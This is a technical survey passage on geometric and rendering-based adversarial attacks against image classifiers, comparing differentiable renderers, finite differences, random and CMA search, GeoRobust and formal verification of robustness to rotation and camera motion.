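$$\frac{dI}{d\theta} = \int_{\text{pixel}} \frac{\partial c}{\partial \theta}\,dA \;+\; \int_{\text{edges}} (c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,s\;d\ell.$$

The first part adds up the changes in the color c within each surface, for example when a door turns toward the light. The second part adds up, along every visible edge inside the pixel, the color difference between the two sides times the speed s at which the edge moves outward as θ changes. Applying the ordinary chain rule to the renderer gives only the first part.

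A renderer that ignores edges can miss the larger part of the gradient. Suppose the side of a bus has a brightness of 200, the background has a brightness of 40, and the vertical edge between them runs through a pixel. If one degree of yaw moves the edge by 3 pixels, the pixel's brightness changes at a rate of 160 × 3 = 480 levels per degree, but only until the edge leaves the pixel, which happens within a third of a degree. If the turn also brightens the side of the bus by 2 levels per degree, a renderer that ignores edges would compute a slope of at most 2 levels per degree.

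Neither part contains information about hidden surfaces. If the network would mislabel the back of the bus, an attack that starts from a front view gets no information about this from the gradient until the back becomes visible.

### Three ways to differentiate an edge

One solution keeps the sharp image and changes only the derivative. OpenDR, an early differentiable renderer, estimates the derivative at each pixel from its neighbors, so only pixels next to an edge contribute. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer (2018) also includes pixels farther from the edge by replacing the jump in a pixel's color with a linear ramp. If an edge 4 pixels away would change a pixel by 160 levels on reaching it, the ramp has a slope of 40 levels per pixel of movement. A pixel contributes to an edge's gradient only when the resulting color change would improve the loss.

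These gradients differ from the actual gradients of the image that the network receives. In the example, the pixel will not change until the edge has moved the full 4 pixels, and by then the rest of the picture has changed too. Adding up thousands of these estimates can give a direction that makes the attack worse. Kato and colleagues report that the renderer's developers later returned to local gradients to save computation.

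Soft Rasterizer changes the image instead. Every triangle adds some color to a pixel, with a weight that depends on how far the triangle is from the pixel in the image and how far it is from the camera. Pixel colors therefore change smoothly as the triangles move, and the derivative is correct for the image that the renderer draws. But that image is blurry, and a network may react to the blur. A pose that fools the network in the blurry image may not fool it in a sharp one, so an attacker has to check the pose by rendering it again with an ordinary renderer. Narrowing the blurred edge of each triangle makes the image sharper but leaves fewer pixels with a useful gradient.

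Li and colleagues (2018) estimate both parts of the formula above, sampling random points along the edges for the second. This edge sampling is right on average, but any single estimate is noisy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Kato and colleagues name slow rendering and the large variance of the gradients as the method's main drawbacks. Edge sampling also assumes that the scene has no point lights, perfect mirrors or meshes that pass through each other. A later method doesn't need to find the edges explicitly, but it still takes a few seconds to tens of seconds to compute the gradients for one image.

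Better treatment of edges can correct the direction of a step, but it can't remove low maxima that come from the network.

### Lighting and small changes of shape

Changing the light moves no edges as long as the scene has no shadows. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) used this to attack a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Its renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant light sources, light that bounces only once, and no shadows. It describes the incoming light as a sum of spherical harmonics, much as a row of pixels can be described as a sum of Fourier waves. The harmonics come in bands, from uniform light (l = 0) to finer patterns. The transformation parameters are the coefficients for bands 0 to 6, with 49 per color channel and 147 in total.

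In one color channel, a point with surface color ρ that faces in direction n has the brightness

$$I = \rho \sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} A_l\,U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(n).$$

The attacker controls the coefficients U. The harmonics Y and the factors A are fixed, so the image is linear in U, just as ReColorAdv's image is linear in its grid colors. Apart from clipping, only the network can make the loss uneven.

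Only 93 of the attack's 147 parameters affect the image, and about 27 of those have most of the effect. A matte surface collects light from half of all directions, which averages out fine patterns. According to the formulas in the paper, the size of A is 3.14, 2.09 and 0.79 for bands 0, 1 and 2, but only 0.13 for band 4, 0.05 for band 6, and zero for bands 3 and 5. In each channel, 18 of the 49 coefficients therefore have no effect on the image, and the nine in bands 0 to 2 have most of the effect.

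Gradient descent on these coefficients usually fooled the network in fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. In two examples, the network's labels were "miniskirt" and "water tower". When Liu and colleagues limited the change in each coefficient to 0.1, adversarial lights fooled the network more often than random lights did. This suggests that gradients help with a few dozen effective parameters, but the evidence is limited because the comparison was with random changes of the same size, not with a random search that keeps the best of many tries.

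Liu and colleagues also tried a more realistic model of daylight with only three parameters: the haziness of the air and two angles for the sun's position. One more application of the chain rule carries the gradient from the lighting coefficients to these parameters. They still found adversarial skies but write, without giving success rates, that having so few parameters made this harder. The difficulty fits the idea that gradient ascent works poorly in low dimensions, but a simpler explanation is that natural skies are a small part of all possible lightings and may contain fewer errors. A grid search over the three parameters could separate the two explanations. If it found many harmful skies that gradient ascent missed, that would suggest the difficulty came from gradient ascent rather than from a shortage of errors.

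In attacks on shape, the parameters are the vertex positions. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, which changes their shading. Liu and colleagues ignore the edges, arguing that infinitesimal movements don't change visibility. This is true for a pixel sampled at a single point, because a tiny movement almost never carries an edge across that point, but if a pixel averages over its area, the edge part of the derivative doesn't shrink with the step size. Their gradient therefore omits the edge part, but shading alone was enough for the attack to work.

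They also split the meshes into more than 10,000 vertices, or over 30,000 coordinates, explicitly to give the attack more freedom. With that many coordinates, the attack resembles a flow field more than a rotation. They leave attacks on the poses of jointed figures, such as pedestrians, for future work with renderers that account for changes in visibility.

Adversarial lighting was more useful for training than random lighting. Liu and colleagues added 100 rendered images to CIFAR-100 and tested the trained networks on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Average accuracy was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with random lighting and 65.8% with adversarial lighting. The test covers a single kind of object in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about lighting in general.

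### Searching over six pose parameters

Moving a whole object moves its edges across the image, and *Strike With a Pose* contains the most detailed test of gradients under these conditions. Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 30 detailed 3D models, 20 of them vehicles and the rest mostly things found on a street, and used the ImageNet network Inception-v3 to classify images of them against a plain background. The network correctly classified 83% of ordinary views, in which the object stood upright and turned only about its vertical axis.

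When the six pose parameters were random, the network correctly classified only 3.09% of the median object's poses, so finding any error at all was too easy to show which method was better. Alcorn and colleagues therefore ran targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives a particular wrong label. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random poses, and they ran every method 50 times for each object-label pair.

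Each run began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances from the camera, because distance strongly affected the label. The gradient methods started from the pose with the highest probability for the target label and took 100 steps. The random search used the 300 poses to pick the two most promising distances, then drew 100 more poses at distances between those two.

The differentiable renderer was the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. For the other gradient method, Alcorn and colleagues used a standard renderer without derivatives and estimated them by finite differences:

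$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} \approx \frac{L(\theta_j + h/2) - L(\theta_j - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001.$$

They stored each angle as its cosine and sine, which avoids the artificial boundary at 360° that can trap a search over hue. This turned the six pose parameters into nine.

| Method | Median hit rate | Median probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search at promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
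| Finite-difference gradients | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The hit rate is the share of the 50 runs in which the network gave the target label. The table gives the median over all combinations of object and label.

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the figure for the differentiable renderer is not directly comparable with the other two, because they had to match its lighting to the standard renderer's by eye and prepared the meshes differently. The choice of labels may also have made the test harder, since the 50 labels were common errors in pictures from the standard renderer and may be rarer in pictures from the differentiable one.

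They nevertheless believe that finite differences give better gradients. In preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer, finite differences were also more stable and more effective than the renderer's built-in gradients. This comparison is fairer because the pictures were the same, but they published no numbers for it.

Two attempts to improve the built-in gradients had different results. In one, Alcorn and colleagues replaced the single rotation with a chain of 50 and updated them all at each step. This raised the hit rate and shortened the search, so they used it to get the 32% in the table. The chain can lengthen the steps. If the 50 rotations start near zero, they all receive nearly the same gradient, and together they turn the object about 50 times as far as one rotation would. A larger step size might have had the same effect. The chain can't produce any pose that a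 single rotation can't, and it can't remove a local maximum.

The other attempt dealt with hidden surfaces by placing six cameras on different sides of the object, so that a vertex hidden from one could still receive a gradient from another. The success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat. Alcorn and colleagues tested only these two objects because the method took so much computation.

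### Why finite differences did well

A finite difference measures how the loss changes when the object moves, including the change at the edges. When the angle is near zero, changing its sine by 0.001 turns the object by about 0.06°, which moves an edge 100 pixels from the axis by a tenth of a pixel. If that edge crosses 200 rows of pixels at a slight slant, it passes the centers of about 20 pixels, which switch completely from one surface to the other. The total change is the same as if all 200 pixels had changed by a tenth. The estimate therefore includes the edge part of the formula, even though the renderer has no derivative at any of these pixels. The estimate is noisy when few pixels switch, because a short edge may pass one center or none.

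Smoothing is unlikely to be the reason. A finite difference gives the average slope between two points, so a wide gap between them can level out small bumps in the loss, but a gap of 0.06° is tiny compared with the structure of the loss surface. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network recognized and changed one angle at a time to 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw. The random values were 3.6° apart on average, so the test could have missed smaller harmful changes.

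The starting point probably did more to help the search avoid low local maxima. The search began at the best of 300 poses, which in many runs may already have been on the slope of a high peak. Gradient ascent over two-dimensional rotations usually lacked this advantage because it began at a single random setting.

Finite differences also used far more renders than random search. Each step needs two renders per parameter, or 18 in this case, so 100 steps plus the 300 renders at the start make 2,100, compared with 400 for random search. The difference is large enough to explain the better hit rate. For an object and label where 400 random poses hit the target in 78% of runs, about 670 poses would raise the hit rate to 92%, and 2,100 would raise it above 99%, if each pose has the same chance of success. More poses would help less if the search sometimes picks a range of distances in which the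 target label doesn't occur.

The experiment therefore shows that finite differences are more effective per step, not per render. It is unclear whether extra random poses would also match the higher probability of the target label. The built-in gradients did worst for the time they took, because the standard renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one. Even 1,800 standard renders probably took less time than 100 differentiable ones.

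Finite differences require more renders as the number of parameters grows. Nine parameters are manageable, but a mesh with 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates and would need 60,000 renders for a single step. An attack on pose can therefore use finite differences, but an attack on shape needs a differentiable renderer.

Attackers often have to work without a differentiable renderer. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, note that photorealistic driving and flight simulators such as CARLA and AirSim provide no derivatives. Differentiable renderers lack features such as moving traffic and complex weather. An attacker changing a pose, a camera or a lamp in a simulator without derivatives has to estimate the gradient or search without it.

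### Camera positions and a search without gradients

A network's failure on an upside-down bus may only mean that its training data contained none. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out this explanation by training networks on about half a million images rendered with random camera and light settings, then looking for errors within the same ranges. Their scenes have ten camera parameters: three each for the camera's position, the point it is aimed at and its upward direction, and one for the field of view. Each light adds eleven more parameters.

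They used Redner, a renderer based on Li and colleagues' edge sampling, so they had a gradient that accounts for moving edges. They write that gradient descent "struggled to find in-distribution errors" and blame the low dimension of the problem. They knew the renderer well, as one of them, Tzu-Mao Li, had developed edge sampling. But they give this result in one sentence, without figures, step sizes or a loss surface, so it is a report of experience rather than a measurement.

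Noise in the gradient could be another cause. Madan and colleagues gave all objects the same plain material and kept the background constant so that the networks couldn't rely on either. Without surface texture, moving the camera changes the image mostly at outlines and in shading. The gradient therefore depends heavily on the edge samples, which have a large variance. Repeating the descent with many more samples per image would show whether noise was the obstacle. If the descent still failed, low maxima would be the likelier cause.

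Their replacement, CMA-Search, needs only the network's output. It starts at the camera parameters of a correctly classified image and draws nearby settings from a bell-shaped distribution. It keeps the settings for which the network gives the correct label the lowest probability, moves the center of the distribution toward them and stretches it in the directions that lowered that probability. It repeats this until the label is wrong, up to 15 times. The distribution's width adapts separately in each direction, so the method also works with parameters in different units, such as a field of view in degrees and a position in units of length.

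The table shows how often the search found an error near a correctly classified image. The camera change is averaged over successful searches and given as a share of the allowed range.

| Network | Camera search | Camera change | Light search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| Network with blur before subsampling | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
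| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |

The ResNet-18 classified about 75% of new images from the same distribution correctly. If the search finds an error near 71% of those correctly classified images, only about 22% of all images remain correct, so ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to the worst case here. Networks that withstand two-dimensional shifts did somewhat better, but small camera movements still caused errors about half the time. Each rate comes from 20 images in each of ten repetitions, so small differences between networks are unreliable.

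Madan and colleagues found no clear region of camera positions where errors clustered. Harmful settings seem to be scattered among harmless ones, as they are for rotation angles. The success of CMA-Search is therefore as much evidence that harmful settings are common as that the search is good. Testing random settings in the same small neighborhood, with the same number of renders, would separate these two explanations. The simple evolution strategy described earlier did worse than ten random guesses on MNIST, so a search without gradients isn't necessarily a good one.

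Madan and colleagues support the argument about dimension with evidence that involves no images. They cite earlier work in which PGD found errors of this kind only in artificial data with more than 60 dimensions. CMA-Search found an error near almost every correctly classified point in 20-dimensional artificial data, unless the training set was very large. Such data have no edges, pixels or interpolation, so these cannot explain why gradients would fail there. But the two results come from different experiments, and the comparison would be stronger if both searches had attacked the same network.

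The number of parameters can't fully explain the difference in results, since finite differences worked with nine parameters in the pose experiment and gradient descent did badly with ten in this one. The two experiments also differed in the source of the gradient, the starting point, and the task. A pose attack could search every orientation, while Madan and colleagues looked for an error close to a given image.

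### Neural scenes and Gaussian splats

Most attacks through renderers don't change pose, camera or lighting. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works on the subject, 24 of them attacks. Fifteen works changed textures, seven changed geometry, five changed an object's pose, two changed the lighting and one changed the camera.

An attack by Zeng and colleagues (2019) is one of the few that change pose and light. It moves point lights and also finds object poses that make a visual question-answering system describe the scene wrongly. In an earlier version of this work, the renderer was a neural network trained to imitate image formation, so it was differentiable everywhere. Liu and colleagues object that such a network draws pictures in the style of its training data, and that the attack took 12 minutes on average. Madan and colleagues add that a neural renderer's internal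 values form a high-dimensional description of the scene. If an attack changes these values instead of the pose itself, its success is weak evidence about gradients in six dimensions.

Newer renderers remove hard edges from the scene description. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that returns a color and a density for any point in space. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colors along it, weighted by density. It never picks a single triangle, so the pixel's color has a derivative with respect to the camera. The color can still change steeply at outlines, where the density rises quickly, and the attacked network's loss is as uneven as before.

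According to Hull and colleagues, Shahreza and Marcel (2023) used a NeRF of a face to optimize the camera's rotation until a face recognition system accepted the picture as the target person. ViewFool (2022) trained a NeRF on 100 pictures of each object and searched for viewpoints that fool a classifier. A vision transformer resisted these viewpoints better than a ResNet-50 did. In Madan and colleagues' experiment, the transformers were easier to fool than the other networks, but they were trained only on rendered images and were less accurate to begin with.

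Gaussian splatting builds a scene from many blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, color and opacity. The blobs fade out gradually, which softens outlines much as Soft Rasterizer does. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies PGD directly to the blobs. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes another gradient attack, MPAM-3DGS, which changes all five of these properties to fool the object detector YOLOv5 and a ResNet-101. *ComplicitSplat* criticizes earlier attacks of this kind for changing the whole scene drastically or leaving visible flaws.

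Such attacks change the scene's contents rather than the camera pose, and they have several parameters for every blob. Their success is closer to that of flow-field attacks than rotation attacks. The same renderers would allow a more direct test of the role of dimension. An attacker could first keep the blobs fixed and optimize only the six camera-pose parameters, then optimize more and more of the blobs as well, comparing gradient ascent with random search at every stage. The outlines would be equally soft throughout, so the treatment of edges could not explain a difference between stages.

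## Ways to strengthen and check a gradient attack

When gradient ascent keeps stopping on low peaks, an attacker can try more starting points, smooth the loss surface or measure slopes over a wider area. None of these changes shows whether the attack has reached the worst case, so a tester also needs an independent check, either a better search or a proof that no harmful setting exists.

### More starting points

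If one climb from a random start finds an error with probability p, then k independent climbs find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fair test gives random guesses the same amount of computing time, and a climb of 20 steps costs about as much as 40 guesses. If a share q of all settings is harmful, the climb beats guessing only when

$$p > 1-(1-q)^{40}.$$

If one setting in a hundred is harmful, the right-hand side is 0.33, so guessing works better than climbing with p = 0.2. Ten climbs succeed 89% of the time, while 400 guesses succeed 98% of the time. If only one setting in a thousand is harmful and p is still 0.2, the guesses succeed just 33% of the time, while the climbs still succeed 89% of the time. Restarts are worthwhile when harmful regions are small but the slopes leading into them are wide.

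As with random guesses, repetition helps less when p varies between images. If a climb succeeds with probability 0.4 on half the images and almost never on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but ten climbs find errors on only about 50% of the images.

An attacker can also test random settings first, then run gradient ascent from the best one. The compute for 400 runs covers 200 random settings and 100 gradient steps. With three parameters, 200 settings are sparse, roughly 10° apart in angle and one pixel apart in each shift, so gradient steps have room to improve on them. If the attack keeps the best point it has visited, it can't do worse than the 200 guesses alone, but it can still miss a narrow peak between the samples. Taking 20 steps from each of the five best samples uses the same compute and makes the attack less dependent on a single starting point.

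The pose attacks on 3D objects started from the best of 300 random poses, but the results don't show how much this contributed to the attacks' success. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues used one random start per image, so we don't know how much restarts would narrow the gap between their gradient attack and grid search.

### Smoothing the loss surface

Smoothing replaces the loss at θ with its average over nearby settings:

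$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\big],$$

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution and σ sets its width. Parameters with different units need different widths.

Consider the ripple that interpolation blur can add to the loss, which repeats with every pixel of shift. For a ripple cos(2πa), averaging over noisy shifts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(2\pi(a+\sigma z))\big] = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi a).$$

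Smoothing with σ = 0.25 pixels shrinks the ripple to 29% of its height, and σ = 0.5 shrinks it to less than 1%. In the earlier model of a false maximum, the loss rose by 0.1 per pixel overall, while blur added slopes as steep as −0.4. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 weakens the steepest of these to about −0.07. The upward trend then outweighs these slopes everywhere, so gradient ascent passes all the false maxima.

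Smoothing out wider bumps takes wider noise. Three layers with a stride of 2 can produce a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, and noise with σ = 0.25 pixels shrinks that pattern by only 2%. Shrinking it by 71% takes σ = 2 pixels, and an average that wide is hardly local when the allowed set ends at 3 pixels.

Smoothing can also move the peak away from the true worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 between 11° and 15°, 0.8 between −25° and −5°, and 0 elsewhere. With σ = 2°, the narrow region's smoothed peak is 0.68, while the broad region's is still 0.8. A search that finds the highest smoothed loss would therefore settle in the wrong region, and reducing σ after that doesn't help. The attacker should at least check the label at every noisy setting, since each one is also a random guess.

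To climb the smoothed surface, an attacker usually averages the gradients at several noisy settings. This works with the bilinear sampler, where the loss has kinks but no jumps. If the loss jumps, the average is biased. Take a loss that is 0 below 10° and 1 above it. Its gradient is zero at every noisy angle, so the average is zero too, although the smoothed loss rises by 0.20 per degree at 10° when σ = 2°. An estimate from loss values avoids this error:

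$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\,z\big].$$

It registers the jump for the same reason that finite differences registered moving edges in the pose attacks. But it is noisy, and with 100 draws its typical error in this example is 0.03 per degree.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Twenty steps with ten noisy gradients each take as much as ten separate 20-step runs of gradient ascent, so smoothing is worthwhile only if it works better than restarts.

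### Slopes from a wider neighborhood

Linearized multi-sampling, a sampler by Jiang and colleagues, changes how the attack computes the slope at each pixel but keeps the same loss. It draws eight random positions around an output pixel, with a spread of about one output pixel, sends them through the transform, and reads the source image at each resulting position with bilinear interpolation. Then it fits a plane to the eight brightness values and uses the plane's slope in the chain rule. If the transform magnifies the image so much that all eight positions fall within one source pixel, the sampler adds extra noise to spread them out.

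In the earlier row of pixels with values 10, 50, 20 and 200, the bilinear slope at position 1.1 is −30. Readings at 0.1, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.1 give 14, 34, 47, 32 and 38, and the best-fitting line through them has a slope of +9.2. (The positions are evenly spaced here to make the numbers easy to check.) A search for brightness that uses this slope would move toward the 200 instead of back to the 50, even though brightness falls at first in that direction.

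Jiang and colleagues tested the sampler on image alignment, using gradient steps to undo a random rotation, shift and change of scale. In 80 trials, it recovered the correct alignment more often than bilinear sampling did, even when the output was as large as the source. The advantage was greatest for natural photographs.

They also used it to train German traffic sign classifiers that had a spatial transformer in front. The table gives test errors for an ordinary transformer and for one that combines several smaller transformations. The last column is for images reduced to an eighth of their width and height.

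| Transformer | Sampler | Full size | Reduced 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | bilinear | 6.29% | 15.31% |
| Ordinary | linearized | 6.08% | 10.89% |
| Several steps | bilinear | 5.68% | 9.80% |
| Several steps | linearized | 4.85% | 6.10% |

The full-size results are more relevant to an attack, because rotations and shifts don't shrink the image. At full size, the gain was less than one percentage point. On MNIST, both samplers had an error rate of 1.4%.

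Widening the noise involves the same trade-off as smoothing. In a test, it allowed alignment to succeed from more distant starting points, but the final alignment was less accurate and the image blurrier. Jiang and colleagues note that their sampler's output differs slightly from the bilinear one even at the normal setting, because the fitted plane also has an offset. An attacker should therefore confirm each error on an image produced by ordinary bilinear sampling.

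The sampler takes about 1.5 times as long as bilinear sampling in the forward pass and 2.5 times as long in the backward pass. This slowdown matters little if the network takes up most of the running time. A more serious limit is that the new slopes replace only the transform's part of the chain rule, so the method can't remove peaks that the network creates. Jiang and colleagues did not design it as an attack or test it as one, and its value for finding harmful rotations is still unknown.

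### Searching the whole box with GeoRobust

The highest loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A simple check is to try random transform parameters using the same amount of compute. If any of them gives a higher loss, the gradient attack missed the worst case. If none does, the worst-case loss may still be higher than what either method found.

GeoRobust, the search by Wang and colleagues that outperformed gradient ascent in the runway tests, covers the allowed set more systematically. It looks for the lowest margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score and is negative when the model misclassifies the image. The search follows DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), a 1993 method that repeatedly splits the allowed set into smaller boxes and tests the center of each.

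If the attacker may rotate an image by up to 30° either way, DIRECT first tests 0°, then −20° and 20°, which gives three boxes, each 20° wide. If the margins are 3 at −20°, 4 at 0° and 1 at 20°, the next round splits the box around 20° into three and tests 13.3° and 26.7°. If the margins there are −0.5 and 2, the search has found an error at 13.3° after five tests.

In the next round, DIRECT compares boxes of different sizes. If the margin changes by at most K per degree (K is called the Lipschitz constant), a box with margin m at its center and a half-width of h degrees can't contain a margin below m − Kh. This bound is −0.5 − 3.33K for the small box around 13.3° and 3 − 10K for the large box around −20°. The small box has the lower bound when K is below 0.525, and the large box does when K is above it. DIRECT doesn't require a value for K. It splits every box that would have the lowest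 bound for some K, unless the possible improvement is negligible, so it splits both of these boxes. It leaves the box around 0° for later because the box around −20° is the same size and has a lower margin at its center.

With three parameters, the first round tests the center and two points along each axis. GeoRobust also relaxes the selection rule to split several boxes of the same size at once, because a graphics processor can test many images together.

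The table gives the share of images that each method classified as robust for a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unaltered images. The number of network runs per image is in parentheses.

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Rotation, shift and scale | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

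GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image for all three transformations together, and the grid took 251 seconds. GeoRobust's lower figure for rotation and shift may mean it found errors the grid missed. The figure may also reflect images for which GeoRobust found no error but couldn't rule one out.

### What GeoRobust guarantees

Every round splits at least one of the largest boxes, so no region remains unexplored forever. If K is finite, Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

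$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

Here K measures change across the full range of each parameter. If the margin can change by 1 per degree and the range is 40° wide, K is at least 40. With K = 40 and three parameters, the formula guarantees only that the result after 150 rounds is within about 7.5 of the minimum. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.5 would take about 512,000 rounds. The search may come much closer in practice.

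To judge an image after a limited number of tests, GeoRobust estimates K from the steepest slope it has observed. It then subtracts the possible drop within the best box from the lowest margin found, and counts the image as verified if the result is positive. This isn't a proof, because the true K can be larger than any observed slope and the minimum may lie in another box. Suppose the margin is 4 at 0° and 3 at both −20° and 20°. The steepest observed slope is 0.05 per degree and the best box extends 10° from its center, so the estimated minimum is 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.5. If the margin dipped below zero in a narrow range around 12°, the estimate would still be 2.5 and GeoRobust would wrongly count the image as verified.

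Further tests make such an oversight less likely. With one parameter, GeoRobust's estimates appeared reliable when checked against a fine grid. On CIFAR-10, it verified 66.4% of images for rotations of up to 30°, the same share as a grid search. With more parameters, many images remained undecided. For the transformer Swin, GeoRobust found no error on 34.6% of images but estimated that only 13.2% were safe.

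The guarantee also fails if the loss jumps, because no finite K can cover a jump. Theau and Ducoffe note that this can happen in their landing system when a change to the image makes a different detection the most confident one, and they exclude shifts for this reason. The guarantee requires that the same detection remain the most confident throughout the range and that the runway corners never form a pattern that makes the position solver unstable. Theau and Ducoffe treat camera roll as meeting these conditions.

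They also report that GeoRobust prunes more than 80% of the search space within ten rounds. But this figure counts every box the search hasn't currently selected, and such a box can still contain the worst case. In the rotation example with K = 1, the margin in the unselected box around 0° could be as low as −6, compared with −3.8 in the small box around 13.3°.

### Bounds that hold for every setting

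A proof needs bounds that also hold between the tested settings. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) computes such bounds for each pixel and passes them to a neural network verifier.

Suppose a row of pixels has values 10, 50 and 20, and the reading position s moves from 0 to 2. The value rises to 50 and then falls to 20. The simplest bound is an interval, which allows any value from 10 to 50 at every position. One straight line above the curve and one below give a tighter bound. Two lines above it, 10 + 40s and 80 − 30s, match the curve exactly if the program always uses the lower one. Below the curve, the best bound is the straight line from 10 to 20, because any line that got closer would cross the curve. The area between the bounds is 80 for the interval, 70 with one line on each side, and 35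 with two lines above and one below.

For a real transform, Batten and colleagues sample parameter values and fit the lines so that they hold at every sample. The pixel value may still cross a line between samples, so they find the largest possible violation to within a small error and shift the line by that amount. This step also uses a Lipschitz constant, but only for one pixel of the transformed image. They can bound that constant from the differences between neighboring pixels and how the reading position moves, whereas GeoRobust has to estimate the constant of the whole network.

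The bounds then go to VENUS, a program that represents the network as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. If no image within the bounds changes the label, the network is safe for every permitted setting. If VENUS finds an image that changes the label, the result may be a false alarm, because the bounds also include images that no real setting produces.

Batten and colleagues tested 50 MNIST images on a small network with two convolutional layers, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. For a 10° rotation, two-piece bounds certified 48% of the images, compared with 20% for single lines. In the single-line run, the verifier found an actual error on only 2% of the images, so the true robust share could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. The average time was about 17 minutes. For a 15° rotation of a fully connected network with six layers, the method certified only 2% of the images.

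Splitting the range into small pieces gives much better results. With a different convolutional network on MNIST, Batten and colleagues divided a 30° range into ten pieces and certified 92.9% of images, close to the network's 99.1% accuracy. But splitting the ranges of three parameters into ten pieces each would require 1,000 separate proofs per image.

### Proofs for camera motion

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended these bounds to camera motion in May 2026. Their method covers flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a map that includes perspective. For a yaw of ψ, an output pixel at horizontal position u reads from

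$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the image center. With f = 50 and a yaw of 5°, the center pixel reads from 4.4 pixels farther right, and a pixel 10 places right of center reads from 4.6 pixels farther right. The denominator reaches zero at a large angle, where the position has no finite slope. In their tests this happened only beyond 72°, far outside the ranges they verified.

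Their program is also faster. For a 5° rotation on CIFAR-10, it computed the bounds in 99 seconds per image, compared with 910 seconds for Batten and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of 100 images from each collection that they could certify.

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
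| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues read the low figures as evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but some of the failures may come from loose bounds, which get looser as the range widens. On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. For the traffic signs, verification took about 89 minutes on average and ran out of time in 178 cases. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1°.

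Proofs of this kind are therefore practical only for small networks and narrow ranges. A successful proof shows that no setting in the range is harmful for that image, but if the proof fails, a tester still has to search for one.

### Gradient steps as a source of training examples

A search that misses the worst case can still produce useful training examples. Yang and colleagues trained two sets of networks, choosing the transformed images with S-PGD for one set and worst-of-10 for the other. Training was otherwise the same and included a penalty for giving different raw scores to an image and its transformed version. The table shows mean accuracy over five training runs.

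| Images | Test | Worst-of-10 | S-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no attack | 90.11% | 89.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | grid search | 75.9% | 77.80% |
| SVHN | no attack | 96.30% | 96.11% |
| SVHN | grid search | 92.04% | 92.32% |

S-PGD's five steps need about as many network runs as ten guesses. Yang and colleagues conclude that S-PGD is more efficient, even compared with worst-of-20.

That advantage seems to depend on the penalty. Without it, worst-of-10 training gave 71.17% accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10 and 90.35% on SVHN. The S-PGD networks in the earlier comparison of attacks, which also appear to have been trained without it, reached 69.74% and 87.29%.

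The random starts may explain why S-PGD works for training even though it is a weak attack. Training on CIFAR-10 used each image about 100 times, with a new random start each time, so the network saw settings from across the allowed set. The gradient steps only had to make each setting slightly harder for the network, whereas an attack on a trained network has to find a harmful setting in a single search.

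The penalty mattered more than the choice of search. When Yang and colleagues trained with one random transformation per image and penalized differences between the predicted probabilities, accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10 was 73.50%, higher than when they trained on the worst of 10 random transformations without the penalty.
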